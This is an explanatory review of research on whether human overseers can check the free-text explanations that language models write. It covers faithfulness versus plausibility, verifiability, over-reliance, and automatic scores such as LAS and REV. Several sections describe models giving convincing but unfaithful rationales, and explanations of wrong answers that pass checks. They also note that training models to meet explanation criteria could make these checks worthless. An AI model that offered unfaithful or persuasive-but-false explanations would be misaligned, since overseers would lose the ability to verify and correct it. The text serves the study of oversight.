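# Whether People Can Check the Explanations That AI Models Write

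## What it means to check a model's explanation

A language model is a computer program that writes text, and people use such models to answer questions, check facts and prepare decisions. Most models can also write out reasons for an answer in ordinary prose, which researchers call an explanation or a rationale. Older methods of explaining a model highlighted the input words that most influenced its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a move from highlighting to free text. Free text is easier to read, but *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that language models readily supply a palatable explanation with no guarantee that the answer is correct or that the explanation reflects how they reached it.

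An overseer, or reviewer, is a person who must decide whether to accept a model's answer or behavior, often based on little more than the model's explanation. Researchers have proposed criteria for telling good explanations from bad ones, but whether these help an overseer depends on what the overseer is trying to find out.

A collection of everyday-knowledge problems includes the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", with the answer "refrigerator". *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022), which proposes an automatic score for new information, pairs this answer with the explanation "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." It calls such explanations vacuous because they combine the question and answer into a statement without adding a reason.

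Suppose a reviewer also sees two other explanations of the same answer. The first is that mushrooms keep ageing after harvest and that cold slows the ageing. This is new information, meaning content that is relevant to the answer but appears in neither the question nor the answer. The second is that mushrooms last 5 to 7 days at 1.5 °C and 2 days at 4.5 °C, according to *Mushroom* (2002), a storage guide from the University of California, Davis. A reader could look up these figures in the guide.

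### Three separate checks

The reviewer may only want to know whether "refrigerator" is correct. This answer check does not require the explanation. A reviewer who cooks can do it from memory, and anyone else can keep half the mushrooms in the refrigerator and half on the counter for a few days, then compare them. The vacuous explanation does not help with this check, but the explanation about ageing helps a reader who can judge whether cold has that effect.

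An argument check is more demanding because the reviewer must find out whether every step of the written reasoning is true and follows. Part of this is quick for the cited explanation, since both storage times are in the UC Davis guide. But the guide gives no storage time for mushrooms at room temperature, and the answer depends on comparing room temperature with refrigeration. A careful reader can fill the gap from another part of the same page, which shows that the mushrooms' respiration, a usual sign of how fast produce ages, is about four times as high at 20 °C as at 5 °C. The temperature of the refrigerator matters too. *Refrigeration and Food Safety*, a consumer guide, advises setting it at 40 °F (about 4.4 °C) or below. At the top of that range, the UC Davis storage time is two days, which is shorter than most people would mean by keeping something fresh for the week.

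A right answer can come with a bad argument. Suppose the model had written that mushrooms belong in the refrigerator because disease ruins most of them after harvest and cold holds disease back. This sounds right because refrigeration does slow the growth of bacteria. But according to UC Davis, disease is generally a minor cause of loss after harvest compared with ageing and rough handling. The answer would still pass a check, even though the argument for it is wrong. A strictly deductive argument with true premises and valid steps cannot lead to a false conclusion, but everyday explanations are seldom that strict. A reader who finds no fault in one therefore has good reason to believe the answer but does not have proof that it is correct.

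An explanation can also be checked for faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reason is the one that actually produced the answer. A model might choose "refrigerator" only because that word often appears near "kept fresh" in its training texts, and then write the explanation about ageing. The answer would be correct and the argument sound, but the explanation would be unfaithful. Or a model might choose "a damp cupboard" because mushrooms need moist air, and give that reason. Its answer would be wrong but its explanation faithful, and an overseer could learn a good deal from the explanation because it would show the mistake.

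Which check matters depends on what the reader wants to do. Someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom needs the answer to be correct. A teacher who wants to use the explanation in class needs the argument to be sound. An engineer deciding whether to trust the model with more questions has reason to care about faithfulness, which is whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer, because a model that got the right answer by associating words may fail when the wording changes.

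### Plausibility against faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, whether or not it is true or faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often confused plausibility with faithfulness, and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it has legal consequences.

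An explanation can sound good to people without reflecting how the model made its prediction. This can happen when developers train a separate component to write explanations by showing it ones that people wrote. The component learns what sounds like a good explanation to people, but nothing in that training ties its output to the process inside the model that made the prediction.

A reader cannot detect the problem by reading more carefully, either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. In their view, a human rating of an explanation measures its plausibility, whatever the researcher asks the rater. They also reject testing explanations against the correct answer, because an explanation method should work when the model is wrong as well as when it is right.

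They also argue that an explanation isn't shown to be faithful just because it helps people make better decisions. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words. When its answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. People using it would soon do better at their task because the more sensible-looking highlights accompany the right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. The example is extreme, but a prose explanation can also help people check an answer while misleading them about the model.

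*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* also warns against expecting complete faithfulness. Any explanation loses something by simplifying the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find a case where the two don't match. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular models, tasks or kinds of input, and to ask when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

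Researchers define plausibility differently. Sun uses the term in a milder sense, for an explanation that appears coherent and understandable, and adds a separate property, utility, for whether the explanation helps a person reach a goal such as a more accurate decision. The addition is useful because a clear explanation may not improve its reader's decisions. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility more harshly, as an aim of whoever does the explaining, akin to persuasion, and describes its pursuit in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

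### Traces, summaries and explanations written afterwards

How likely a model's stated reasons are to be the real ones depends on when they are written and whether the model that gave the answer also wrote them. A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes before its answer. Palod and colleagues caution against treating a trace as a record of how the answer came about, which readers tend to do because the model draws on the trace in producing the answer. They cite evidence that traces are not faithful accounts of the model's computation and can lead to correct answers without making sense to a person.

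There is less reason to treat an explanation as a record of how the model reached its answer when the model writes it after the answer, because the model only has to produce text that fits. Chen and colleagues trained models in three arrangements. One model wrote a rationale and then an answer, another wrote the answer first, and a third received the correct answer along with the question and wrote only a rationale. The third model made no choice that its rationale could be faithful to, though the rationale could still be informative about the subject of the question.

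Sometimes one model explains another model's answer. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 answered exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote explanations arguing for R1's answers. Readers could not have told from the text that a different model wrote the explanations.

Users of the big commercial models usually see a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. According to Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace of the company's Claude models. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but many current models return an empty field unless the developer asks for the summary. Asking Claude to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may lead to a refusal on several models. OpenAI also withholds its models' reasoning text from developers. Google's *Gemini thinking*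 lists an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning, which is always returned, and an optional summary.

A summary gives an overseer one more thing to check. It is faithful to the model only if it matches the trace and the trace matches what produced the answer. Someone who never sees the trace cannot compare the summary with it, so outside readers have to trust Anthropic's statement that its summaries preserve the key ideas.

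### The criteria and what each is for

Six criteria recur in the research on explanations. For each one, the table lists the fault it is meant to rule out and an explanation of the answer "refrigerator" that has that fault.

| Criterion | Fault it is meant to keep out | Explanation with that fault |
|---|---|---|
| Adds new information | A statement of the answer in the place of a reason | "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." |
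| Does not restate the input | Padding that makes a thin reason look thorough | "The question is about mushrooms and about freshness. Freshness matters for mushrooms. Cold helps." |
| Cites specific evidence | Claims that a reader has no way to look up | "Experts agree that mushrooms belong in the cold." |
| Supports the answer given | Reasons that belong to some other answer | "Mushrooms need moist air, so a damp cupboard suits them." |
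| Is factually true | Mistaken or invented facts | "Disease ruins most mushrooms after harvest, and cold prevents it." |
| Shows why the other answers are wrong | Reasons that fit several answers equally well | "Mushrooms should stay out of the sun." |

An explanation can be true and still not help a reader choose between the alternatives. For example, the fact that mushrooms should stay out of the sun doesn't help a reader choose between a cupboard and a refrigerator, because both are out of the sun. Researchers call an explanation contrastive if it addresses the alternatives.

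Most of the list appears in the rating scheme of *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024), in which people rated 3,500 explanations of everyday-reasoning questions. Raters chose among four levels of new information, from none to ample, and marked separately whether an explanation contained anything unnecessary. They also recorded which answer the explanation supported, without assuming that it was the one the model had given. *ACORN* treats a mismatch as a sign of unfaithfulness, which is reasonable, but a match doesn't establish faithfulness, because an explanation can support the model's answer without being the reason for it.

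Unlike the other demands, the demand for specific evidence concerns what the reader can do next. In *Show, Don't TELL* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, the instructions for ranking explanations call for a specific claim that a sceptical reader can verify in the document, and an account of why the evidence supports the conclusion. The account matters because a model could cite the mushroom guide, a real source with real figures, for almost any claim about mushrooms.

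Several of the criteria deliberately ignore truth. Chen and colleagues told their raters that the answer could be wrong and that the explanation might contain logical mistakes, and asked them to ignore both. This makes sense if the goal is to measure only the amount of information. Brassard and colleagues did ask about truth, but had raters judge the facts in an explanation regardless of their relevance, so a true but irrelevant remark would pass.

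The damp cupboard example shows that an explanation can have several strengths and still support a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers "a damp cupboard" and explains, citing the UC Davis guide, that mushrooms need a relative humidity of 95 to 98 percent to keep from drying out, and that the air in many refrigerators is too dry. The explanation supports the answer, adds information, names a source that a reader can open and addresses the main alternative. The humidity figure is correct. The only mistake is the step from moist air to a cupboard, since moisture does not slow ageing at room temperature. To notice this, a reviewer has to know or look up something about temperature. A reviewer who opens the guide will find the storage temperature just above the humidity figure.

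### Over-reliance and the duty to oversee

Over-reliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, as a reviewer does by accepting the damp cupboard. Palod and colleagues measure a closely related quantity, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a reviewer sees eight answers, four of them wrong, and accepts five, two of them wrong, then false trust is two in five, while the reviewer has over-relied on two of the four wrong answers. Neither measure is enough alone, because a reviewer can avoid both errors by rejecting every answer, including the correct ones.

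The EU's AI Act already takes this weakness into account. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them interpret the output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, this duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

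## The theory of when an explanation makes an answer checkable

A person can override an AI's wrong answer only after noticing that it is wrong, and experiments conflict on whether explanations help people notice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple theory to account for the conflict, arguing that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

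The theory covers only cases where an AI recommends an answer to a single problem and a person makes the final decision. Fok and Weld measure success by complementary performance, which means the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They chose this strict standard because an explanation can also raise people's accuracy by persuading them to follow an AI that is better at the task than they are. In the studies where explanations seemed to help this way, the AI alone still did better than the pair.

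### Mazes and certificates

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI outputs whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and draws one as its explanation. A person given only the word "yes" would have to trust the AI or solve the maze, but the drawing lets them check the answer by tracing the path. If the path crosses no walls, the answer is right. Otherwise, they can ignore the AI and solve the maze themselves, so they only have to solve the mazes where the AI's path failed.

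Explanations that let a person check an AI's answers can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 classes with 80 percent accuracy, and an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time but whose explanations always let the person tell whether its answer is right. The person accepts the AI's answer for that 10 percent and classifies the other 90 percent alone, getting 80 percent of them right. Together they are right 82 percent of the time.

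Fok and Weld compare the drawn path to what computer scientists call a certificate. Nobody knows a fast way to solve every large case of the problems called NP-complete, but a proposed solution to one is quick to check. One such problem is coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match. Finding a coloring can mean searching through a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The certificate is the coloring itself, and checking it only requires looking at each link once. The comparison is loose, because a computer can solve a maze far more easily than an NP-complete problem, but a person with a large maze on paper faces a similar gap between finding a path and tracing one.

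A certificate can prove a "yes" answer but not a "no". A legal path proves that there is a way out, but an illegal path does not prove that there is none, because the AI may have missed a legal one. No single path could show that the exit is out of reach, so this kind of explanation gives a reviewer little help when the AI answers "no".

Some claims are easier to refute than to prove. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. An organizer can refute the claim by finding one speaker with a keynote until 10:30 and a panel from 10:15, but checking a few entries and finding no clash doesn't prove it. In the paper's method, the organizer checks requirements drawn at random from a complete list, so a faulty schedule has a known chance of failing each check, however the model defends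 the schedule.

The chance that a random check finds a fault can be very small. If the schedule breaks one requirement out of 100, a random check misses the fault 99 times in 100. The organizer would need 299 independent checks to have less than a 5 percent chance of missing it, but only 100 to go through the whole list. Spot checks save work when faults are common, or when one check can expose a fault anywhere in the answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also account for the mistakes people make while checking. These mistakes make each passed check weaker evidence that the schedule is correct, and they give a correct schedule more chances to fail.

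Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree. They expect that a drawing of 90 percent of the path through the maze would still help, because the person has little left to find. But if the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a path to the recommended exit is not much use, since the person also needs to know how far away the others are. Fok and Weld conjecture that the shortest paths to all three exits would help. The person would still have to trust that each path is the shortest to its exit, because the drawing cannot show that.

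Most explanations researchers have tested are nothing like a path. Many highlight the words or features that influenced the AI, which helps with some questions but not others. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a reader can check the answer against a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The review does contain that praise, so a reader has to read the rest of it to find the mistake. A bad explanation can also come with a right answer. The reader may then reject the answer, or at best has to work it out from scratch.

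### The evidence from 29 results

Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. For each result, they judged whether the explanations enabled verification and whether the human-AI team achieved complementary performance.

| | Team beat both person and AI | Team beat both, but perhaps not because of the explanations | Team did not beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations enabled verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
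| Explanations did not enable verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The three results in the middle column are ambiguous because people also beat both baselines when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

Chance is unlikely to explain this pattern. Five "enabled verification" labels assigned at random among the 26 clear results would match the five successes about once in 66,000 tries. A more serious objection is that Fok and Weld assigned the labels themselves, when the outcomes were already known, and they describe no procedure for assigning them.

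Two of the studies can be used to test the labels, because both asked multiple-choice questions about the same collection of stories, each around 5,000 words long. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people 90 seconds with a story and two arguments, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Each argument came with up to three quotations, and readers could click a quotation to see it in the story. Fok and Weld labeled this as not enabling verification.

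In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes and a model to chat with, a setup that Fok and Weld classify as enabling verification. Participants verified answers, often by asking the model for a quotation and looking for it in the story. They scored 76.8 percent, compared with 66.9 percent for the model at its best and 48.6 percent for people alone. These figures exclude one participant who, without help, did far better than the others.

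But Parrish and colleagues' readers had quotations with links from the start, which is arguably a better tool for checking. The quotations raised accuracy, and adding the arguments did not raise it further. The shorter time limit may justify the different label, but then the label describes the whole experiment, not just the explanation. The study is also an odd fit for the table because people wrote the arguments and no AI recommended an answer.

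The table lists a third study as enabling verification, but that label is harder to defend. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) had people answer quiz questions with a model's help and told them not to use search engines. One question was what percentage of people wanted Richard Nixon removed from office before he resigned, and a model's reply to that gives the reader almost nothing to check. People with a model generally did better than the person or the model alone, though not in every subject.

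Bowman and colleagues found the same thing on exam questions from the same source, where people using the model scored 75.4 percent, compared with 65.6 percent for the model alone and 57.2 percent for people alone. They note that participants had limited means of checking facts. Some participants asked the model about each possible answer in a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation in between to expose inconsistencies. If this counts as verification, so would almost any conversation with a model, and the theory would rule out very little.

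The maze studies are better evidence because the researchers controlled how hard the answers were to check and stated their predictions in advance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) predicted that a drawn path would reduce over-reliance more in mazes that were harder to solve unaided. The path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes and made no difference in the smallest, but the effect they expected in medium-sized mazes did not appear. Explanations that only describe the model's workings may instead help more with easy decisions. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that such explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones.

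There is also a mathematical objection to the theory. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an explanation computed from the problem and the AI's answer adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. This reasoner also knows how every problem relates to the truth, which no reviewer does. Explanations can therefore help only people who cannot work out for themselves everything that the problem and answer imply. The maze example fits this result, because the path adds no information to the maze but saves the work of finding a way through.

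The disagreement is over explanations that help without revealing the answer. Guo and colleagues point out that signs that a model is unreliable may lead people to make better use of their own knowledge. They also reanalyzed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which highlighting random words raised people's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for highlights meant to show what influenced the model. Nobody can verify an answer from random highlights. Fok and Weld count the same experiment as a failure because people working with the AI did not beat the AI alone. Their theory is therefore more defensible as a claim about complementary performance than as a claim about every improvement in people's decisions.

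### Faithfulness and single decisions

Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability when a person faces an isolated decision. People often solve a problem by intuition and then justify the solution by careful reasoning. The justification is unfaithful, but someone else can still use it to check the solution. A list of the numerical weights in a large statistical model is a faithful account of how it decides, but nobody could use it to check an answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) similarly argues that what language models write about their own answers does not describe how they produced them, but can help a user evaluate them.

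Suppose an office rejects unsigned forms, and a model that screens them writes, "The form is unsigned, so it was rejected." A clerk can confirm this rejection by looking at the empty signature box, whatever happened inside the model. But suppose the model checks for signatures only on forms from one district and lets unsigned forms from other districts through. Every rejection would still pass the clerk's check, and a clerk who saw only the rejections would never notice the pattern. An auditor could find it by comparing forms from different districts or by reading an explanation that faithfully mentioned the district.

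Fok and Weld exclude auditing and debugging from their claim, and accept that faithful explanations may help with both. The two positions are compatible, but many overseers have both jobs, because someone who reviews a model's decisions every day is also deciding whether to keep using it.

### What each criterion can guarantee

The explanation about the unsigned form is also a restatement. If the question was "Should the office accept this unsigned form?" and the answer was "No", the explanation adds nothing to them, so it would fail a test for new information, just as the sentence about keeping mushrooms in the refrigerator does. But it gives the full and true reason, and the clerk can check it at a glance. Unlike the question about the mushrooms, the question about the form already contains the reason. An explanation that restates nothing can also be wrong, as the argument for keeping mushrooms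 in a damp cupboard is.

New information helps a reader check an answer only if the reader can check the information too. A reader who can't find out whether cold slows the ageing of mushrooms has to take that claim on trust as well as the answer.

Cited evidence can settle an answer only if the reader can open it and it entails the claim, meaning that the claim cannot be false if the evidence is true. The sentence about Einstein's birthplace meets both conditions, but the humidity figure in the damp cupboard explanation meets only the first, because mushrooms can need moist air and still spoil in a cupboard. It is also not hard to find a real quotation to support a wrong answer. Half of the 2,944 arguments that Parrish and colleagues collected defend wrong answers, and the writers supported these with passages from the stories too.

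Much useful evidence supports an answer without entailing it, so meeting a criterion often makes an answer more probable rather than certain. How much more probable depends on how often explanations of wrong answers also meet the criterion. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. The table compares two criteria, each met by 95 percent of the explanations of right answers. The first is also met by 90 percent of the explanations of wrong answers, and the second, stricter one by only 30 percent.

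| | 90% of wrong answers pass | 30% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 90 | 30 |
| Chance that an answer is right if its explanation passes | 90.5% | 96.6% |
| Chance that an answer is right if its explanation fails | 81.8% | 39.1% |

Before reading the explanation, a reviewer should be 90 percent confident in the answer. A pass on the looser criterion raises this only to about 90.5 percent. A pass on the stricter criterion raises it to about 96.6 percent, and a failure is a strong warning that the answer is wrong. Under both criteria, 95 percent of right answers come with explanations that pass, so a reviewer learns little from that figure without the matching one for wrong answers. Some explanations can make an answer certain. If the answer is "yes, this maze can be solved" and the explanation is a legal path through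 it, the answer must be right.

The share of wrong answers that pass may also change. If developers train a model to write explanations that meet the criterion, its wrong answers may start to pass as often as its right ones, and a pass would then be no evidence that an answer is right. This is why Zhang, Foster and Sedoc count a passed check as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing the check, however the model responds.

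### When explaining takes too long

Fok and Weld trace their theory to psychological research on groups. One member with the right solution to a mathematical puzzle can often convince all the others, but the group must share a system of terms and rules and have enough information to solve the puzzle. The others must also know enough to recognize a correct solution, and the member who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

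*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues that an explanation can fail for lack of time alone, even when both sides are honest and share some knowledge. It models explaining as a search in which the explainer goes through its connected concepts one by one until it reaches one the listener also knows, and then uses that concept to explain the new idea. If the explainer knows 300 concepts and the listener shares 10 of them, the search takes about 27 attempts on average, rising to about 273 if the explainer knows 3,000 and the listener still shares only 10. Because each attempt takes time, it can be rational for both to give up before they find a shared concept, and a more knowledgeable explainer may have less reason to start.

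Some of the model's simplifying assumptions make explaining look easier than it is. The listener accepts any chain of connections, however long, whereas a careful reviewer would have to check each link. On the other hand, a good teacher does not try concepts at random, and a reader can check some answers without understanding where they came from, as in the maze example. The argument applies best to answers that have no short certificate and depend on knowledge the reviewer lacks.

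In those cases, Truong and colleagues expect people to fall back on trust. They consider it a poor substitute, because someone who accepts an answer on trust cannot adapt it to a new problem or explain it to anyone else, and because a convincing but spurious explanation can lead people to trust the model more than they should. Their remedy is a record of reliability in a particular field, like the one that lets people trust a calculator. Such a record would provide the 90 percent figure in the example above, but someone would first have to check many of the model's answers by other means. It would also not show which answers are wrong, so a reviewer who accepts every answer because the model is usually right will be right only as often as the model.

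## Automatic measures of new information and restatement

Developers comparing models have thousands of explanations to judge, too many to review by hand, so researchers have tried to score explanations automatically on whether they add anything to the question and the answer. Most of these scores depend on a second model, which predicts the answer once with the explanation and once without it. The more the explanation improves the prediction, the higher it scores.

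### Predicting the answer with and without the explanation

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used this approach to measure simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict a model's answers. They replaced the human reader with a simulator, a small language model called T5 trained to predict another model's answers. For each question, they recorded whether the simulator predicted correctly from the question alone and from the question with the explanation. An explanation gains a point if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and loses a point if it does the opposite.

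An explanation can earn that point just by giving away the answer, which researchers call label leakage (the "label" is the answer). To limit this effect, Hase and colleagues also had the simulator predict from the explanation alone, and counted the explanation as leaking if the prediction was right. They averaged the points separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then took the mean of the two averages as the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS).

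Suppose 80 explanations out of 100 leak, and they raise the simulator's accuracy from 70 to 95 percent. The other 20 lower it from 50 to 40 percent. The average gain across all 100 explanations is 18 points, but LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it averages a gain of 25 and a loss of 10 to get 7.5 points.

The adjustment reduces the effect of leakage but does not remove it. "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" counts as leaking, but it still earns a point whenever the simulator could not have predicted "refrigerator" from the question. LAS also cannot be calculated if every explanation leaks, and many do. The simulator could name the answer from about 85 percent of the explanations people wrote in one collection of everyday questions, and from about 97 percent in a collection about whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues do not consider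 leakage a fault in itself, because a good explanation often makes the answer obvious.

Three of the researchers tested the simulator by doing its task themselves on 600 examples. Their results matched the simulator's fairly well on which explanations leaked (rank correlation 0.53), but less well on whether a particular explanation helped (0.29).

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) used a simpler score, later called rationale quality (RQ), which is the second model's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. The score doesn't adjust for leakage, and the second model has to predict the correct answer instead of the first model's answer. People's explanations of everyday questions raised the second model's accuracy by 21 points, while explanations from a model that also had to answer the questions lowered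 it by 6. The model's explanations may not have been bad, because an explanation that supports a wrong answer will lead the second model away from the correct one.

Vacuous explanations do well on both LAS and RQ. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tested them on ECQA, a collection of everyday questions with detailed human-written explanations. The vacuous explanations scored higher than the human-written ones on LAS (0.43 versus 0.37) and slightly lower on RQ (0.40 versus 0.43). Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, proposed that a good measure of this kind should give its highest scores to reference explanations, respond to changes in an explanation's meaning, and stay reliable whether the model is good or bad at its task. None of the existing measures they tested met all three requirements.

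### REV and the vacuous baseline

Chen and colleagues designed their score, REV, so that a vacuous explanation would get about zero. They compare each explanation with a vacuous explanation of the same answer, rather than with no explanation. A program writes this baseline, called *b*, from the question and the answer.

In information theory, the new information in an explanation *r* is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the answer *y* for someone who has already read *b*. Calculating this exactly would require the true probability of every answer given every text, which nobody knows. Chen and colleagues therefore measure usable information, meaning what a particular kind of model can extract from the text. They train two evaluators to predict the correct answer, using explanations that people wrote. One evaluator, *g′*, reads only *b*, and the other, *g*, reads both *r* and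 *b*. The score for a single explanation is

REV = log *g*[*r*, *b*](*y*) − log *g′*[*b*](*y*)

where *g*[*r*, *b*](*y*) is the probability that *g* gives to the answer, and *g′*[*b*](*y*) is the probability that *g′* gives to it. A positive score means the explanation made the answer more probable than the baseline did. Zero means it added nothing, and a negative score means it pointed away from the answer.

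The table shows how this would work for the answer "refrigerator", with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Explanation | Probability from *b* alone | Probability from *r* and *b* | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mushrooms keep ageing after harvest, and cold slows the ageing." | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Mushrooms need moist air, so a damp cupboard suits them." | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 |

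A score of 0.41 means that the explanation multiplied the probability of the answer by 1.5.

The probability from *b* is only 0.60, even though *b* contains the word "refrigerator", because *g′* is given neither the question nor the list of possible answers. It has to identify which part of "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" is the answer, and "mushrooms" and "fresh" are also candidates. A perfect reader might need no help with this, but a trained model is often uncertain, so the explanation can still raise the probability.

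An explanation can also raise the REV score without giving a reason. Jiang and colleagues found that repeating the question produced a score of 0.436, although a person who already has the question would learn nothing from reading it again. A likely cause is that a question such as "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" lets the evaluator look for a place in the baseline.

A baseline that already predicts the answer well also limits how high an explanation can score. Because no probability can exceed 1, the score cannot exceed −log *g′*[*b*](*y*). If *g′* already gives the answer a probability of 0.93, even a perfect explanation can score only about 0.07. This limit affects how to interpret the averages that Chen and colleagues reported for four collections.

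| Collection | Explanations by people | Explanations by a model given the correct answer | Explanations by a model of its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuaRTz (how one quantity affects another) | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| ECQA (everyday questions) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| CoS-E (everyday questions, with explanations of lower quality) | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

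Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI scores to explanations that follow a template, such as "A implies B", but the baseline may also be partly responsible. One e-SNLI example pairs "A dog running in the surf" with "A dog is at the beach", and its baseline is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." The word "indicates" nearly states the answer, which is that the second sentence follows from the first. Even a good explanation, such as that surf is found at beaches, would score close to zero.

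### Agreement with people

Chen and colleagues compared REV with people's judgments on 230 ECQA questions. Each question came with four explanations: one by a person, one by a model given the correct answer, one by a model that answered first, and one by a model that explained first. Raters judged how much information each explanation added, and their average ratings put the four sources in that order. REV produced the same order, while LAS and RQ swapped the last two. This favors REV, but a score can put four averages in the right order and still be a poor guide to how people judge individual explanations.

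Another test used 250 explanations that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, wrote for correct answers. Treating a positive REV score as a judgment that the explanation supported the answer matched people's judgments 80 percent of the time. LAS and RQ were zero for more than half of these explanations, because they detect an effect only when the explanation changes the second model's prediction. Chen and colleagues describe the explanations as high quality, so labeling every one as supporting the answer might have matched people's judgments about as often as REV did.

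REV did better at detecting irrelevant remarks. Chen and colleagues took sentences from a database of general facts that mentioned the correct answer but did not explain it. These averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for people's explanations of the same questions. For a question about how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, "Bark is covering" scored −4.37. But some single sentences got strange scores. For a question about where to put a car near your house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as high as the 0.48 for a sensible explanation of the same answer.

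### Scores for right and wrong answers

For an overseer, the most important result is that a REV score gives almost no help in checking whether an answer is right. When GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA wrote out their reasoning before answering everyday questions, GPT-3 was right 77 percent of the time and LaMDA 59 percent. Yet LaMDA's explanations had a slightly higher average REV score, 0.99 compared with 0.92 for GPT-3. Within each model, the scores for right and wrong answers were also distributed similarly.

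This follows from the formula, which contains the model's answer but not the correct one. Suppose the model answers "a damp cupboard" and explains that mushrooms need moist air. If the explanation raises the probability of "a damp cupboard" from 0.40 to 0.80, it scores 0.69, more than the 0.41 for the explanation about ageing in the table above. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV can give high scores to explanations of wrong answers, and recommend using it alongside a measure of accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, which developers have for a test collection but an overseer usually lacks.

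REV does not test whether the explanation is true either. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues added random noise to a model's input to see how the scores would change. The question was what is likely to happen if you do housework all day, and the correct answer was "get tired". Without noise, the model gave that answer, and its explanation, which only restated the answer, scored 1.36. With a lot of noise, the model answered "backache", and its nonsensical explanation, that backache is being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line, scored 1.33.

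The problem remains in more recent models. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of REV to three models that answer questions about images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for right answers was only 0.004 higher than for wrong ones.

The scores also depend on how the evaluators were built. Evaluators learn from explanations that people wrote, so one trained on uninformative explanations may never learn to use a good reason. CoS-E has many uninformative explanations, and on that dataset the model's explanations of correct answers scored higher than the human-written ones the evaluator had learned from. When Chen and colleagues built evaluators from four different models, all four ranked the sources of explanations in the same order but gave them different scores. A developer therefore cannot use one passing score for every evaluator.

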